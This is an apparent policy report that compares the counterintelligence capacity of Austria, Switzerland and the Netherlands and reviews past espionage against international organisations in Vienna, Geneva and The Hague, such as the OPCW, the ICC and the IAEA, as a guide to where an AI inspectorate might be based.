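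Refusing accreditation can bring retaliation too. In October 2026 Russia expelled Austria's trade delegate, Elisabeth Mindlberger, apparently because of a long dispute over accrediting Russia's own trade representative in Austria. The timing made the expulsion look like a response to the four expulsions a few days earlier, but trend.at, citing the newspaper *Die Presse*, reports that Russia had made the decision more than two weeks before the news came out.

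A host country that expels an officer risks retaliation even when the victim is an organisation. If Austria expelled an officer for stealing an inspectorate's files, it could lose a diplomat in Moscow or Beijing, while the inspectorate would lose nobody. Austria can accept such losses more easily now that its economic ties with Russia have shrunk. *Breaking the dependency* (2026), an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, gives this and the make-up of the governing coalition as reasons for Austria's harder line. It warns that the change may not last, since some political forces want to return to trade and investment with Russia. Austria's good record since 2025 is encouraging but rather short for judging a site where an inspectorate might stay for fifty years.

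Expulsion can also deprive the host's intelligence service of suspects it already knows. The four Russians expelled in October had been on internal lists of suspects for some time, according to the magazine *Profil*, cited in Meduza's *Austria orders expulsion of four Russian diplomats suspected of spying* (2026). The DSN could have watched whom they met. It may not know their replacements, and identifying the officers among them could take years.

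This is a good argument for waiting a few weeks to identify an officer's sources. It is a much weaker argument for leaving the officer in place for years, especially for the inspectorate, which loses secrets while the host learns about foreign intelligence. An inspectorate would want to know about the leak early enough to change its inspection plans, even if the host wasn't ready to expel anyone.

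Austria's foreign ministry told the Rechnungshof, the national audit office, that declaring someone persona non grata is of limited use in preventing spying. The ministry regards expulsion as a last-resort penalty for misconduct it has already established, and considers refusing visas and formally summoning ambassadors more preventive. The auditors broadly agreed but replied that expulsions could also have a preventive effect in other states.

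Other evidence suggests that expulsions do damage if many countries act together. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, said in November 2022 that European countries had expelled more than 600 Russian officials that year, over 400 of whom they judged to be spies. He called it the most significant strategic blow to Russian intelligence in recent European history. McCallum had an interest in praising a policy his own service supported, but the shift to proxies that the DSN describes also suggests that the expulsions did damage, since Russian services would hardly have needed proxies if new diplomats could easily have taken over the work.

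A move to proxies is only a partial success, because proxies can still photograph buildings and follow people. But they have no immunity, so the police can arrest them, and they are less able to befriend a delegate at a reception. Having fewer trained officers in the city therefore helps an inspectorate, whose delegates and staff are the main targets, even if the total amount of spying stays the same.

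The effect of an expulsion depends mostly on who, if anyone, fills the empty post. If a third of the 117 Russian diplomats in August 2026 were intelligence officers, there were 39 of them, and the four expulsions in October may have removed about a tenth. If Austria gives visas to four new officers, this gain will last only a few months. If it keeps refusing the officers it recognises, Russia has to send people without a known intelligence background or leave the posts empty. Expulsions and refusals therefore work much better together, and a host's refusal figures deserve at least as much attention as the expulsions that make the news.

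## Judging a host state's counterintelligence service

Someone has to recognise an officer as a spy before the host state can refuse them a visa or expel them. This is mainly the job of the DSN in Vienna, the FIS in Geneva and the AIVD in The Hague, where the MIVD covers military matters. Since outsiders can't watch these services at work, they have to judge them by asking questions that separate a capable service from a weak one.

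### Seven questions for a host

1. Does the law tell the service to protect international organisations, or only the host state?
2. How many people work on counterespionage, how many posts are empty, and does the money keep up with the work?
3. Which communications may the service intercept, on suspicion of which crimes, and who has to approve?
4. How does the service check its own staff and contractors, and who escapes the checks?
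5. Do foreign services trust it with their secrets?
6. Whom has it caught, how long had they been spying, and who noticed them first?
7. Can anyone outside the service and its ministry see its files and stop an operation?

The fifth question matters more than its place in the list suggests. A small country's service rarely discovers on its own that a new second secretary used to work for military intelligence in another capital. It usually learns this from a foreign partner, and partners stop sharing when they think their information will leak.

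### How Austria lost its partners' trust

On 28 February 2018, police searched the offices of Austria's former counterintelligence service, the BVT, and the homes of several officials. Prosecutors investigating alleged abuse of office had ordered the searches. The police came from a unit that normally dealt with street crime, and they took large amounts of data. A Vienna court later ruled that most of the searches had been unlawful.

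Intelligence services share information on the condition that they control who reads it. The raid put BVT files in the hands of police and prosecutors whom no partner had approved, so foreign services had reason to hold back even if nothing leaked. The BVT's standing suffered in the Club de Berne, an informal group of European security services. A review by the group that reached the press in 2019 described serious weaknesses in the BVT's own security.

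The government that took office in 2020 aimed to restore the trust of the public and of partner services, according to the audit by the Rechnungshof Österreich. That November, a gunman killed four people in Vienna, although Slovakia had warned Austria that he had tried to buy ammunition. The DSN replaced the BVT a year later.

No public document measures how far foreign services have regained trust in Austria's DSN. Austria's dozens of visa refusals a year are a hopeful sign, because they rest on intelligence and at least some of the names probably came from abroad. An inspectorate could learn more by asking its member states' services whether they share intelligence freely with the DSN.

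### The Ott case

The BVT also had a spy among its officers, Egisto Ott. On 20 May 2026 a Vienna court convicted him of spying to the detriment of Austria and sentenced him to four years and one month in prison. Murphy (2026) reports in *Austrian former domestic intelligence officer spied for Russia, court finds* that Ott helped Russia hunt down opponents and sold it state laptops and phones. He did so at the behest of Jan Marsalek, a suspected Russian agent and fugitive former executive of the collapsed German payments company Wirecard.

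The court also convicted Ott of misuse of office, bribery, aggravated fraud and breach of trust, but acquitted him of some lesser charges, according to Brussels Signal's *Former Austrian intelligence officer convicted of spying for Russia* (2026). Ott denied the accusations, and his lawyer appealed, according to BB.LV's *Austrian ex-spy sentenced for espionage on behalf of Russia* (2026).

The conviction shows that section 256 can be used to convict an insider despite its narrow wording. But Ott worked for the Austrian state, which also owned the devices, so the harm to Austria was much easier to show than it would be if an IAEA clerk sold the agency's files.

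The timing is more worrying. Nine years passed between his reported suspension and the verdict. Austrian press reports say that the BVT suspended him in 2017 after a warning from a foreign service, and that he then moved to another job in the interior ministry. The indictment covered 2015 to 2022. He was in custody in 2021 and again in 2024. ABC News reported that a court ended the second detention because it saw no current danger of new offences.

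A spy inside the host's counterintelligence service is a particular danger to an inspectorate because the inspectorate has to talk to that service. If the inspectorate reports that a diplomat has approached one of its analysts, the spy could warn the diplomat and reveal the analyst's name.

### Austria's staff and money

The Rechnungshof found that the number of people working on counterespionage grew by 107% in the eight years to 1 January 2025. Nearly all of that growth came after the DSN started work, since the number had risen by only 11% by January 2022. These people made up 16% of the DSN's staff.

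The audit gives percentages but no headcount, so it doesn't show whether the team is large enough. A team of 20 that doubled would still be small for a city with several dozen suspected Russian officers, because following one trained officer around the clock can take a dozen people or more.

In January 2022 only 57% of the DSN's counterespionage posts were filled. Three years later 88% were, so filling the rest would add about 14% to the staff. The DSN had also asked for new posts after an evaluation that began in 2023, but the ministry hadn't fully granted the request by early 2025. The main shortages were in collecting and analysing information and in investigations, which are how the service finds spies. The ministry told the auditors it planned to hire more people despite a tight budget.

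Total spending on the service more than tripled between 2017 and 2024. Austria doesn't track counterespionage spending separately, though the auditors thought it plausible that it had grown at a similar rate. Part of the money went on computers and higher rents for the new organisation.

Overtime payments across the DSN rose by 273% between 2017 and 2024, which the service blamed on growing threats and too few staff. Most of the increase came from a larger payroll, since total personnel costs rose by 183% over the same period and overtime went from 12% to 15% of those costs. But a service that still relies on overtime after doubling its staff has little spare capacity for a sudden crisis at an inspectorate.

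Staffing followed a similar pattern at the Abwehramt, Austria's military counterintelligence service. Its number of counterespionage staff hadn't changed since at least 2008, then more than doubled in 2022. All the counterespionage posts were filled, because the Abwehramt moves its own people into them. The auditors couldn't establish what it spends.

### Reading encrypted messages in Austria

Until recently Austria's service had weak powers for a host of this size. In its preventive work it could obtain data about who contacted whom, but it couldn't read the messages. Parliament changed this in 2025. Oesterreicher's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Staatsschutz- und Nachrichtendienst-Gesetz, das Sicherheitspolizeigesetz, das Telekommunikationsgesetz 2021*, a University of Vienna summary of that April's draft, explains how the new power was meant to work:

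- The DSN first consults an independent legal protection commissioner, then asks the Federal Administrative Court for permission. It must show that milder methods have no prospect of success.
- The court names the apps and the period it allows, for at most three months. The DSN can apply again.
- The DSN installs spyware on the suspect's device and reads messages sent or received during that period. It may not search everything stored on the device.
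- Afterwards it removes or disables the spyware and informs the suspect, unless the commissioner agrees to a delay.

The draft surveillance law limited the use of spyware to preventing attacks that carry a maximum sentence of at least ten years, with an exception for section 256, the offence of spying to Austria's detriment. The proposed section 319a, on spying against organisations based in Austria, has a maximum of five years. If the final law kept the draft's limits and parliament doesn't add an exception for section 319a, the DSN couldn't use spyware against someone suspected only of spying on the inspectorate. It would have to argue that the spying also harmed Austria, which section 319a is supposed to make unnecessary.

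The draft also allowed the DSN to postpone a criminal investigation when its intelligence work was more important, provided nobody's life, health or freedom was in serious danger. The DSN had to report to prosecutors within six months. The delay could help the DSN find a spy's whole network, but the inspectorate might lose files throughout those months without knowing it.

The DSN can't use the spyware yet. State secretary Jörg Leichtfried expects it to be ready at the end of March 2027 and won't name the product, according to AusztriaHirek.hu's *Messenger-Überwachung ab Frühjahr 2027 geplant* (2026). Kurier's *Kommt Messenger-Überwachung?* (2026) reports that the FPÖ and the Greens have asked the Constitutional Court (Verfassungsgerichtshof) to strike the law down, and that the court heard the case in June. On 27 November the court listed the case for its next three-week session of deliberations,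 according to its *Vorschau Dezember 2026*.

Precedent favors the Greens, since the court struck down an earlier spyware law in 2019. In a press release, APA-OTS's *Zadić/Zorba* (2026), they also accuse the government of breaking a promise to raise the penalties for misuse before the software goes into operation. They have a partisan interest, but the complaint is specific enough for the government to answer. Anyone comparing hosts now should treat the spyware power as uncertain.

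### Who checks the checkers in Vienna

The DSN vets its recruits much more thoroughly than the BVT did. Before starting work, recruits declare their finances, foreign ties and contacts with intelligence services. The DSN then searches registers and public online accounts, questions referees and interviews the applicant. It runs a simpler check on adults who share the applicant's home. It checks staff again every three years.

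The Rechnungshof reports that 38 of these checks on staff or applicants did not produce a positive result between January 2022 and January 2025. None of the 38 people was working at the DSN at the end of that period, although two had jobs elsewhere in the interior ministry. The figure is reassuring if the checks caught real risks, but less so if many unsuitable people had already been working at the DSN.

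The law didn't require the full check for some people who know a lot about the service, including interior ministry administrators who handle DSN personnel matters and so know who works there. The ministry said it would consider extending the requirement to them when it next revises the law.

The checks on contractors are weaker still. In October 2021 the ministry hired a company to help design a high-security network for the DSN. The Abwehramt had certified the company that February, but the law behind such certificates covers the safe handling of classified files, not the risk of espionage. The personal checks relied on what people declared about themselves, and the law didn't allow the use of intelligence to verify those declarations.

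In June 2022 a German media company reported that the contractor had links to a former manager of a German payments company, and possibly through him to Russia. The DSN abandoned the contractor's design, at a cost of €1.25 million. Neither the ministry nor the DSN then examined the contractor's other projects for the state or warned other ministries. An inspectorate in Vienna should therefore investigate its own suppliers and not treat an Austrian certificate as proof that a company is safe.

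Outside oversight has improved since the BVT's time. An independent commission began work at the end of 2023 and looks for structural faults in the DSN. Parliament elects its five members for ten years by a two-thirds majority, which makes it hard for one government to fill it with allies. A parliamentary subcommittee, which meets in secret, receives a report on the DSN's work every six months and on its staff and finances every year. The military services don't have to report their resources in this way.

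Parliament has had less success getting information about the spyware. In January an opposition member told the Nationalrat (2026) that three written questions about it had gone unanswered. The auditors didn't examine any operations, because the members of parliament who requested the audit hadn't asked them to. They checked whether rules against spying existed and whether officials followed them in a sample of cases, so their findings can't show how many spies the DSN misses.

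Austria does well on the first question in the checklist. The DSN's tasks expressly include protecting the representatives of international organisations, to the extent Austria's international obligations require. A more precise duty in the host agreement would therefore make the DSN's legal task more precise.

### Switzerland's service

Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service (FIS) is small for the threat it describes. In the early 2020s it had roughly 400 full-time posts for all its work, including counterterrorism and foreign intelligence. Cantonal police officers do much of the fieldwork, so the person most likely to notice a Russian diplomat courting an inspector in Geneva may work for the canton. An inspectorate would need to know how many people the canton assigns to counterintelligence, as well as how many the FIS has.

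The Swiss intelligence law, in force since September 2017, gives the FIS a less explicit task than Austrian law gives its own service. It requires the FIS to detect "prohibited intelligence", a term that refers to the criminal code, whose protection of international organisations is uncertain. But the law's aims also include international security interests, and in its own reports the FIS treats the organisations in Geneva as targets of concern.

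Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service (FIS) has older and broader surveillance powers than its Austrian counterpart. It can tap phones, bug rooms and break into computers to investigate espionage, but the Federal Administrative Court must approve each measure, and then the defence minister must agree after consulting the foreign and justice ministers. This guards well against abuse, but it gives the foreign minister a say in whether to watch a diplomat whose government Switzerland may hope to host for talks.

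The same court ruled in November 2025 that the law on the FIS's interception of radio and cable traffic didn't protect fundamental rights well enough, and gave lawmakers five years to fix it. The government had already begun a revision in 2022, with proposals to extend the intrusive measures to violent extremism and to let the FIS obtain financial data. If an inspectorate opened in Geneva before 2030, the rules on cable interception might change soon afterwards.

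The service's internal problems are a bigger concern. Christian Dussey, who became its head in 2022, reorganised it while the war in Ukraine was adding to its work. Many experienced people left, staff complained about the changes, and in early 2025 he announced that he was leaving too. A reorganisation can improve a service in the long run, but counterespionage depends on people who remember faces and old cases, and new staff need years to build up that knowledge.

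The FIS has also had trouble with its cyber unit. In 2022 the defence ministry disclosed that the unit had collected data from internet companies for years without the required court approval. In June 2025 the public broadcaster SRF, citing an internal investigation, reported that sensitive information had reached Russian intelligence through contacts with the security company Kaspersky, and that partner services had threatened to stop cooperating. If the report is right, Switzerland came close to the kind of break with partner services that Austria suffered in 2018.

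An independent authority audits the FIS, and a parliamentary delegation has wide rights to see secret files. Outsiders know so much about the service's failures partly because of these two bodies, so a host with no published scandals may just have weaker oversight.

### The Dutch services

The Netherlands has far more intelligence staff. The AIVD alone employs about 2,000 people and costs several hundred million euros a year. It runs a joint unit with the MIVD for signals interception and cyber operations. As in Switzerland, these totals cover every task, so an inspectorate should ask for the trend in counterespionage staff and the share of vacant posts, both of which the Austrian auditors obtained.

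Dutch law directs the AIVD to investigate dangers to national security and other important interests of the state. Unlike Austrian law, it doesn't single out international organisations. In practice the Dutch services have protected them, for instance when the MIVD stopped the Russian operation against the OPCW in 2018, and the new espionage offence gives the services a clearer reason to do so.

Under the intelligence law of 2017, the Dutch services may hack devices and intercept cable traffic in bulk only if a minister gives permission and an independent board, the TIB, then finds that permission lawful. The services complained that this process was too slow against hackers who change servers within hours.

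A temporary law has therefore relaxed the rules since July 2024 for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes, such as Russia and China. It replaces some of the TIB's advance checks with supervision during the operation by another independent body, the CTIVD, which can order the services to stop. The services can appeal to the Council of State. This suits an inspectorate fairly well, because its most likely attackers fall under the faster rules. But the law expires in 2028, and the Dutch parliament has to decide what follows it.

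The CTIVD has shown that it will rule against the Dutch intelligence services. In 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it found that the services had unlawfully kept five large datasets and told them to delete the data. Neither Austria's control commission nor the Swiss audit authority has issued a comparable ruling.

Foreign partners have good reason to value the Dutch. The AIVD reportedly gained access to a Russian hacking group in 2014 and passed what it saw to the United States. The Dutch may now trust the United States less. In October 2025 the heads of the AIVD and its military counterpart, the MIVD, told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with American services. An inspectorate that examines American companies might welcome some distance between the Dutch and American services, as long as the Americans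 still pass on warnings.

### Why the number of caught spies is hard to read

Suppose one city has 20 spies and its service catches ten, while another has 200 and its service also catches ten. Both services publish the same figure, though the first is ten times as effective. A rising count can mean either that the service has improved or that more spies have arrived.

The number of recorded cases also depends on the law. The new Dutch offence helped to make the 2025 investigation of the three teenagers possible. If Austria's bill passes, the country will probably record more espionage cases in 2027 even if the amount of spying stays the same. The statistics also include arrests but not blocked visas, although a service that quietly blocks an officer's visa has done better than one that arrests the officer's source three years later.

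How long a spy worked before being stopped is more informative. Ott's indictment covers alleged conduct from 2015 onward, and he was first detained in 2021. The retired Austrian colonel convicted in 2020 had spied for Moscow for decades, according to Murphy. The Dutch teenagers were arrested only about a month after their alleged spying. The comparison is unfair to the Austrians, since a teenager recruited on Telegram is much easier to catch than a trained officer who knows how investigations work. Both Austrian cases also began under the BVT or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the DSN.

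It also helps to ask who first detected the spies. A service that finds spies through its own surveillance can probably find more of them, while one that relies on tips will miss any that its partners miss or choose not to mention. The risk of partners staying silent is real for an inspectorate, because an allied service is unlikely to report its own spies.

On this evidence, the Dutch services are the strongest of the three, mainly because of their size, powers and oversight. Austria's service is improving from a low base, and Switzerland's has good legal powers but an unsettled organisation. In the table, "ask" marks figures that an inspectorate should request from the host before choosing a seat.

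| Check | Austria | Switzerland | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to protect organisations | Explicit for their representatives | Indirect | Indirect |
| Counterespionage staff | 207% of 2017 level at the DSN; headcount not published | About 400 posts in the whole FIS; ask for the share | About 2,000 people in the whole AIVD; ask for the share and for the MIVD |
| Empty counterespionage posts | 12% in January 2025 | Ask | Ask |
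| Spending | More than tripled from 2017 to 2024; counterespionage share not published | Ask | Several hundred million euros a year at the AIVD; ask for the share |
| Breaking into devices | Planned for spring 2027; court ruling pending | Since 2017, with court and ministerial approval | Yes, with independent control |
| Vetting | Strict for DSN staff; gaps for some officials and for contractors | Ask, especially about the cyber unit | Ask, especially about contractors |
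| Partners' trust | Badly damaged in 2018; present level not published | Reportedly under strain over the cyber unit | Strong record; more caution towards the United States |
| Time to detection | About six years from alleged start to first custody in the Ott case | Ask | About a month in the 2025 teenagers' case |
| Outside control | Commission, subcommittee, commissioner and court | Audit authority, parliamentary delegation and court | TIB and CTIVD, both with binding powers |

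## What past operations in the three cities show

A host country's counterintelligence service may be good at catching spies but still do little to protect the organisations in its cities. Reporters, officials and the organisations themselves have described at least twelve operations since the early 2000s that targeted organisations in The Hague, Vienna or Geneva, or people who deal with them.

### The car beside the OPCW

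On 10 April 2018, four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew from Moscow to Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. An assistant from the Russian embassy met them at the airport. They had come to break into the wifi network of the OPCW, which was then examining the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in England. This was a close-access operation, one that needs people or equipment physically near the target.

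According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, the men then rented a Citroën and on 13 April left it in a hotel car park next to the OPCW headquarters, with the boot facing the building. The boot held equipment for getting into the network and collecting users' login details, and a jacket covered the antenna.

The MIVD had noticed the men on 11 April, their second day in the country, while routinely tracking foreign officers. Intelligence from a partner service helped it work out what they were preparing. It stepped in at a quarter to five on 13 April, when the equipment was already running, and escorted all four out of the country that day. According to the minister, this kept the OPCW's systems from being hacked.

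The Netherlands could perhaps have prosecuted the four men, since a diplomatic passport gives no immunity by itself and they had come for a week, not to take up a post. But sending them home was quick, and the MIVD still got their equipment and a receipt for a taxi ride from a street behind a GRU barracks in Moscow. Dutch prosecutors later passed information about the men to the US Justice Department for a criminal case.

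The team had also planned to go to Switzerland. It had train tickets for 17 April and printed pictures of Russian diplomatic buildings in Geneva and Bern, and one officer had researched a laboratory in Spiez that investigates chemical weapons and is accredited by the OPCW. His laptop had also been in Lausanne in September 2016, when the GRU was hacking anti-doping bodies, and in Kuala Lumpur near offices investigating the downing of flight MH17. The unit evidently travelled to its targets as a normal practice. An AI inspectorate that sent material to an outside laboratory for testing would have to protect it there too, possibly in a country with a weaker security service than its host's.

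Russia's foreign ministry called the accusations "big fantasies", according to Dutch News' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). The contents of the car's boot make that denial hard to believe. It is less clear when the OPCW learned of the operation. UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack* reports that the Dutch foreign ministry briefed the OPCW's head on the day the Netherlands went public, almost six months after the operation. He may well have had a private warning in April.

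### An intern with a false name

In April 2022 the Netherlands turned back a man posing as Viktor Muller Ferreira, a Brazilian on his way to an internship at the International Criminal Court. AIVD (2022) identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, a GRU officer and an "illegal". The internship would have given him access to the court's building and computer systems while it was investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine. He could also have looked for sources among his colleagues and perhaps influenced cases.

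The AIVD informed the court and reported him to the immigration service, which put him on the first flight back to Brazil. A Brazilian court later convicted him of using false documents. Russia asked for his extradition, claiming he was a wanted drug trafficker.

The AIVD's statement doesn't explain how he was first recognised. *The Washington Post* reported in 2023 that the Dutch had acted on information from the FBI, which is plausible because he had studied in Washington. The court had already offered him the internship, so its own screening hadn't stopped him. The court deserves little blame for this, because an ordinary background check mostly confirms that a person's documents are consistent, and the AIVD says an identity like his generally takes years to build.

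To get someone a job inside the court, the GRU needed a person with no visible link to Russia. A post at the Russian embassy would have been little use, because it suits an officer who meets sources away from their workplaces, like the SVR officer with a network in the Dutch high-tech sector whom AIVD (2020) exposed. An inexpensive first step for an inspectorate could be to give its interns no access to case files.

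### Two intrusions into the court's network

The court also suffered remote intrusions into its network. In 2023 it had to disconnect systems from the internet to contain one, according to CPO Magazine. It later said the attack had "the objective of espionage", in a statement quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *Latest cyber-attack ‘contained’, says ICC* (2025). The Netherlands helped the court respond.

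There was another intrusion at the International Criminal Court in late June 2025. The court's *ICC detects and contains new sophisticated cyber security incident* (2025) says that its alert system discovered the intrusion swiftly and that the court was still analysing the effects. What the intruders copied on either occasion isn't public.

The court has not publicly named a culprit either. The 2023 attack came after its arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin, and the 2025 attack came seven months after its warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. AP's *‘Sophisticated’ cyber attack contained, says International Criminal Court* (2025) notes that NATO leaders were meeting near the court that week. This timing is weak evidence of who was responsible, because the court has many powerful enemies and has usually done something recently to provoke one of them.

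### The surveillance of the court's prosecutors

*Surveillance and interference* (Abraham and Rapoport, 2024) describes the longest of the operations in The Hague, a nine-year Israeli effort to thwart the International Criminal Court's investigation of alleged crimes in the Palestinian territories. The journalists worked with *The Guardian* and interviewed more than two dozen people, including current and former Israeli intelligence officers, according to L'Orient Today's *Israel has been threatening and spying on senior ICC officials*.

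Most of the reported spying did not require anyone to be in The Hague. Israeli intelligence allegedly intercepted the calls, messages, emails and documents of court officials, including the prosecutor Karim Khan and his predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, according to JURIST's *Netherlands prosecutors to consider allegations of Israel interference with ICC investigation* (2024). Verfassungsblog's *Tackling Israel’s Interference with the International Criminal Court* (2024) says the interception probably took place in Israel, on communications leaving the Netherlands. Even if a prosecutor uses a very secure phone, the other side can intercept the conversation if it has access to the witness's phone company. An AI inspectorate would have this problem with every informant who lived in an inspected country, wherever the inspectorate was based.

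The campaign also included approaches in person. In February 2015 two unidentified people brought an envelope to Bensouda's home in The Hague. It contained cash and a note with an Israeli phone number. Ynetnews reported allegations that Yossi Cohen, then head of Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, contacted her often, turned up unexpectedly where she was and became increasingly threatening.

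Israel denies the reports. According to Ynetnews, Netanyahu's office called them "false and unfounded allegations", and a military spokesperson said the army had never conducted intelligence operations against the court. The army's denial directly contradicts the journalists, who named one of its units among those involved.

The Dutch government summoned the Israeli ambassador and told parliament, without giving details, that it was in close contact with the intelligence services and the court. Dutch prosecutors hadn't opened a case on their own initiative by October 2024, when a group of mostly Palestinian complainants asked them to investigate. A Verfassungsblog post argues that the Netherlands owed the court more, because article 43 of their host agreement requires "effective and adequate action" to protect the court's people from interference. The post concedes that evidence might be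 hard to obtain and that the suspects probably wouldn't appear.

The four Russians, by contrast, were out of the country within hours. The MIVD had caught them with their equipment switched on, while the public case against Israel rests largely on sources who spoke to reporters. The Netherlands was also on much better terms with Israel than with Russia, but an outsider can't tell how much that mattered.

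In 2026 the International Criminal Court's most visible problem has been open pressure from the United States. Investico's *Organisaties die opkomen voor mensenrechten stoppen met leveren bewijsmateriaal* reports that at least twenty human rights organisations have stopped working with the court or drastically reduced their cooperation because of American sanctions. Sanctions aren't espionage, but they can cut off the court's evidence more thoroughly than theft could. The Hague Insider's *The Netherlands prepares new protections for the ICC* (2026) reports that the Dutch are drawing up contingency plans with European partners, including financial protections.

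Protection against Russian spying also remains a cost for the Netherlands. The country will host a special tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine and is working out the cost of protecting it so that other states can share the bill, according to Intelligence Online's *Face aux risques d'espionnage russe, La Haye fait monter la facture* (2026).

### How Iran read its inspectors' papers

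The closest precedent for an AI inspectorate comes from Vienna, where an inspected state obtained confidential IAEA papers. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) reported that Iranian military and nuclear officials got hold of IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006 through what the officials called "intelligence methods". They wrote notes on the reports and discussed how to respond, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived.

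The papers helped Iran because they showed how much the inspectors already knew. Iran International's *Iran Obtained Secret IAEA Documents That Helped Hide Nuclear Information* (2022) explains that Iran could volunteer that information, appear cooperative and keep quiet about the rest. An AI company could do the same. If it learned that inspectors had evidence of one undeclared data centre but not of a second, it could apologise for the first and move the incriminating work to the second, and the inspectors would probably conclude that its compliance had improved.

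Nobody in Vienna is known to have noticed the leak at the time. It came to light because Israel stole an Iranian archive in 2018 and later showed some of the files to reporters. Israel released a set of them on 31 May 2022 (Crisis Group, 2022). Iran's foreign minister had already dismissed the newspaper's report as "lies", according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Israeli PM publishes evidence claiming Iran stole UN nuclear documents* (2022). Israel had an obvious interest in embarrassing Iran, so a reader in 2022 could reasonably have withheld judgement.

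The IAEA then reached a similar conclusion. On 31 May 2025 it delivered *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, a full assessment of Iran's past nuclear work that its board had requested. The report said the IAEA had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had actively collected and analysed the agency's highly confidential documents, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The documents included questions inspectors intended to ask on coming visits, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

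Iran replied within days. In the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), it called the accusation slander, complained that the agency had presented no proof and demanded a retraction. It also argued that the wider report relied on fabricated Israeli material. When asked whether the documents were Iranian ones that Israel had seized, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said they were not and that they belonged to the agency.

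Iran is right that the agency hasn't published its evidence. But the agency has to keep working with Iran and gains little from a false accusation, so its finding deserves considerably more weight than Israel's alone.

It isn't clear whether the 2025 finding concerns the papers from 2004 to 2006 or a later batch. Grossi said the matter dated back "a few years", which suggests a later batch, but he may have meant when the agency discovered it.

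How the information leaked is also unknown. A board report goes to dozens of governments, any of which could leak it. In 2018, for example, Jan Marsalek showed traders in London copies of OPCW papers on the Skripal poisoning, and Austrian investigators later suspected that the papers had leaked from a ministry in Vienna. But inspectors' planned questions would normally stay inside the agency, so they probably leaked through an employee, the agency's computers or the inspectors' own devices. In 2011 diplomats told the Associated Press that IAEA inspectors suspected tampering with phones and laptops they had left unattended in Iran, which a better host city would not have prevented.

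Iran has since shown an interest in Grossi personally. According to SpaceWar, an Iranian documentary in September 2025 included photographs of him that it described as personal, one of them with someone in a Minnie Mouse costume. They may have come from a source as simple as a relative's online album, but the head of an inspectorate should still expect an inspected state to collect such material.

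### The OSCE and the UN's networks

In early November 2016 the OSCE discovered an intruder in its network. It confirmed the breach in December, after *Le Monde* reported that a Western intelligence service blamed the hacking group APT28. In 2018 the MIVD's director linked APT28 to the same GRU unit as the men in the Citroën. The unit could evidently work from Moscow and send people when that wasn't enough.

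In 2018 the German broadcaster ARD reported that Russian intelligence had apparently obtained internal papers from the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine, along with details of staff members' private lives. The mission was reporting on a war in which Russia was involved, so a state under observation had again apparently gathered information about its observers. An inspectorate's field teams may be easier to approach than its headquarters staff.

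Intruders took data from the UN's offices in Geneva and Vienna in 2019, reaching 42 servers, including some at the human rights office. They entered in July through a known software flaw that the UN hadn't fixed, and a similar lapse exposed Red Cross data in 2022. The UN found the 2019 intrusion by the end of August but didn't tell most of its staff, who learned of it the following January from the news site *The New Humanitarian*. EU data protection law would have required a company in Vienna to report a serious breach. Immunity frees an international organisation from such laws, so an inspectorate would need to write the requirement into its own rules. Otherwise, its informants might never learn that somebody had copied their names.

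### Watching the witnesses in Geneva

In Geneva, the people in most danger are often visitors who come to testify against their own governments. Fifteen activists and lawyers told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, for its 2025 investigation *China Targets*, that suspected agents of Beijing had watched or harassed them. Some of this happened inside the UN. Activists once met the UN's human rights chief in an office outside the grounds to avoid attention, but uninvited visitors who said they belonged to a Chinese rights association turned up.

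Such visitors need no diplomatic post or false identity, because non-governmental organisations can apply for UN accreditation, which lets their members into meetings. The consortium examined 106 accredited groups from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan and judged 59 of them to have close ties to the Chinese state or Communist Party. Anyone in the room can note who is talking to whom, though many members of these groups no doubt come only to give speeches. China rejects accusations that it harasses critics abroad.

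These operations expose a person's name or face rather than a file, and that person may suffer the consequences later, at home. Chinese police stopped the activist Cao Shunli at Beijing airport in September 2013 as she was leaving for a training course in Geneva. She died the following March after months in custody.

Switzerland can do little about this surveillance. UN guards, not Swiss police, keep order inside the UN grounds, and photographing someone on a public street is rarely a crime. Article 272 of the Swiss Criminal Code probably doesn't protect short-term visitors either. The Swiss government did acknowledge in a 2025 report that Tibetans and Uyghurs living in the country face this kind of pressure.

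A government may be able to get sensitive information without spying, by asking an organisation's staff. Emma Reilly, an official at the UN human rights office, complained from 2013 that her colleagues were confirming to Chinese diplomats whether particular activists planned to attend the Human Rights Council. The UN has said that it ended the practice in 2015, and it dismissed Reilly in 2021. She and the UN dispute how long the practice lasted and whether it put anyone at risk. An AI inspectorate should ensure that no delegation can learn from its staff who plans to meet the inspectorate.

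Older methods have turned up in Geneva too. In December 2004 the UN confirmed that building work at its headquarters there, the Palais des Nations, had uncovered a listening device in a room where foreign ministers had discussed Iraq the year before. It is not known who planted it, when, or what it picked up. There were many possible culprits, since American and British services have also spied on UN delegations, and malware later appeared in hotels that hosted the Iran nuclear talks.

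Accounts of actual recruitment are rarer, and the best known one concerns a Swiss banker, not the UN. Edward Snowden, who worked for the CIA at the American mission in Geneva, said in 2013 that CIA officers had tried to recruit the banker by getting him drunk, encouraging him to drive home and offering help after his arrest. Ueli Maurer, Switzerland's president at the time, doubted the story. If it is true, the CIA used a mission to the UN as a base for spying on Swiss banks.

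### Sorting the cases

The table adds two cases from 2025 and 2026: the teenagers suspected of mapping wifi networks near Europol and Eurojust, and the Russian antennas in Vienna.

| Operation | People or equipment nearby? | Who brought it to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
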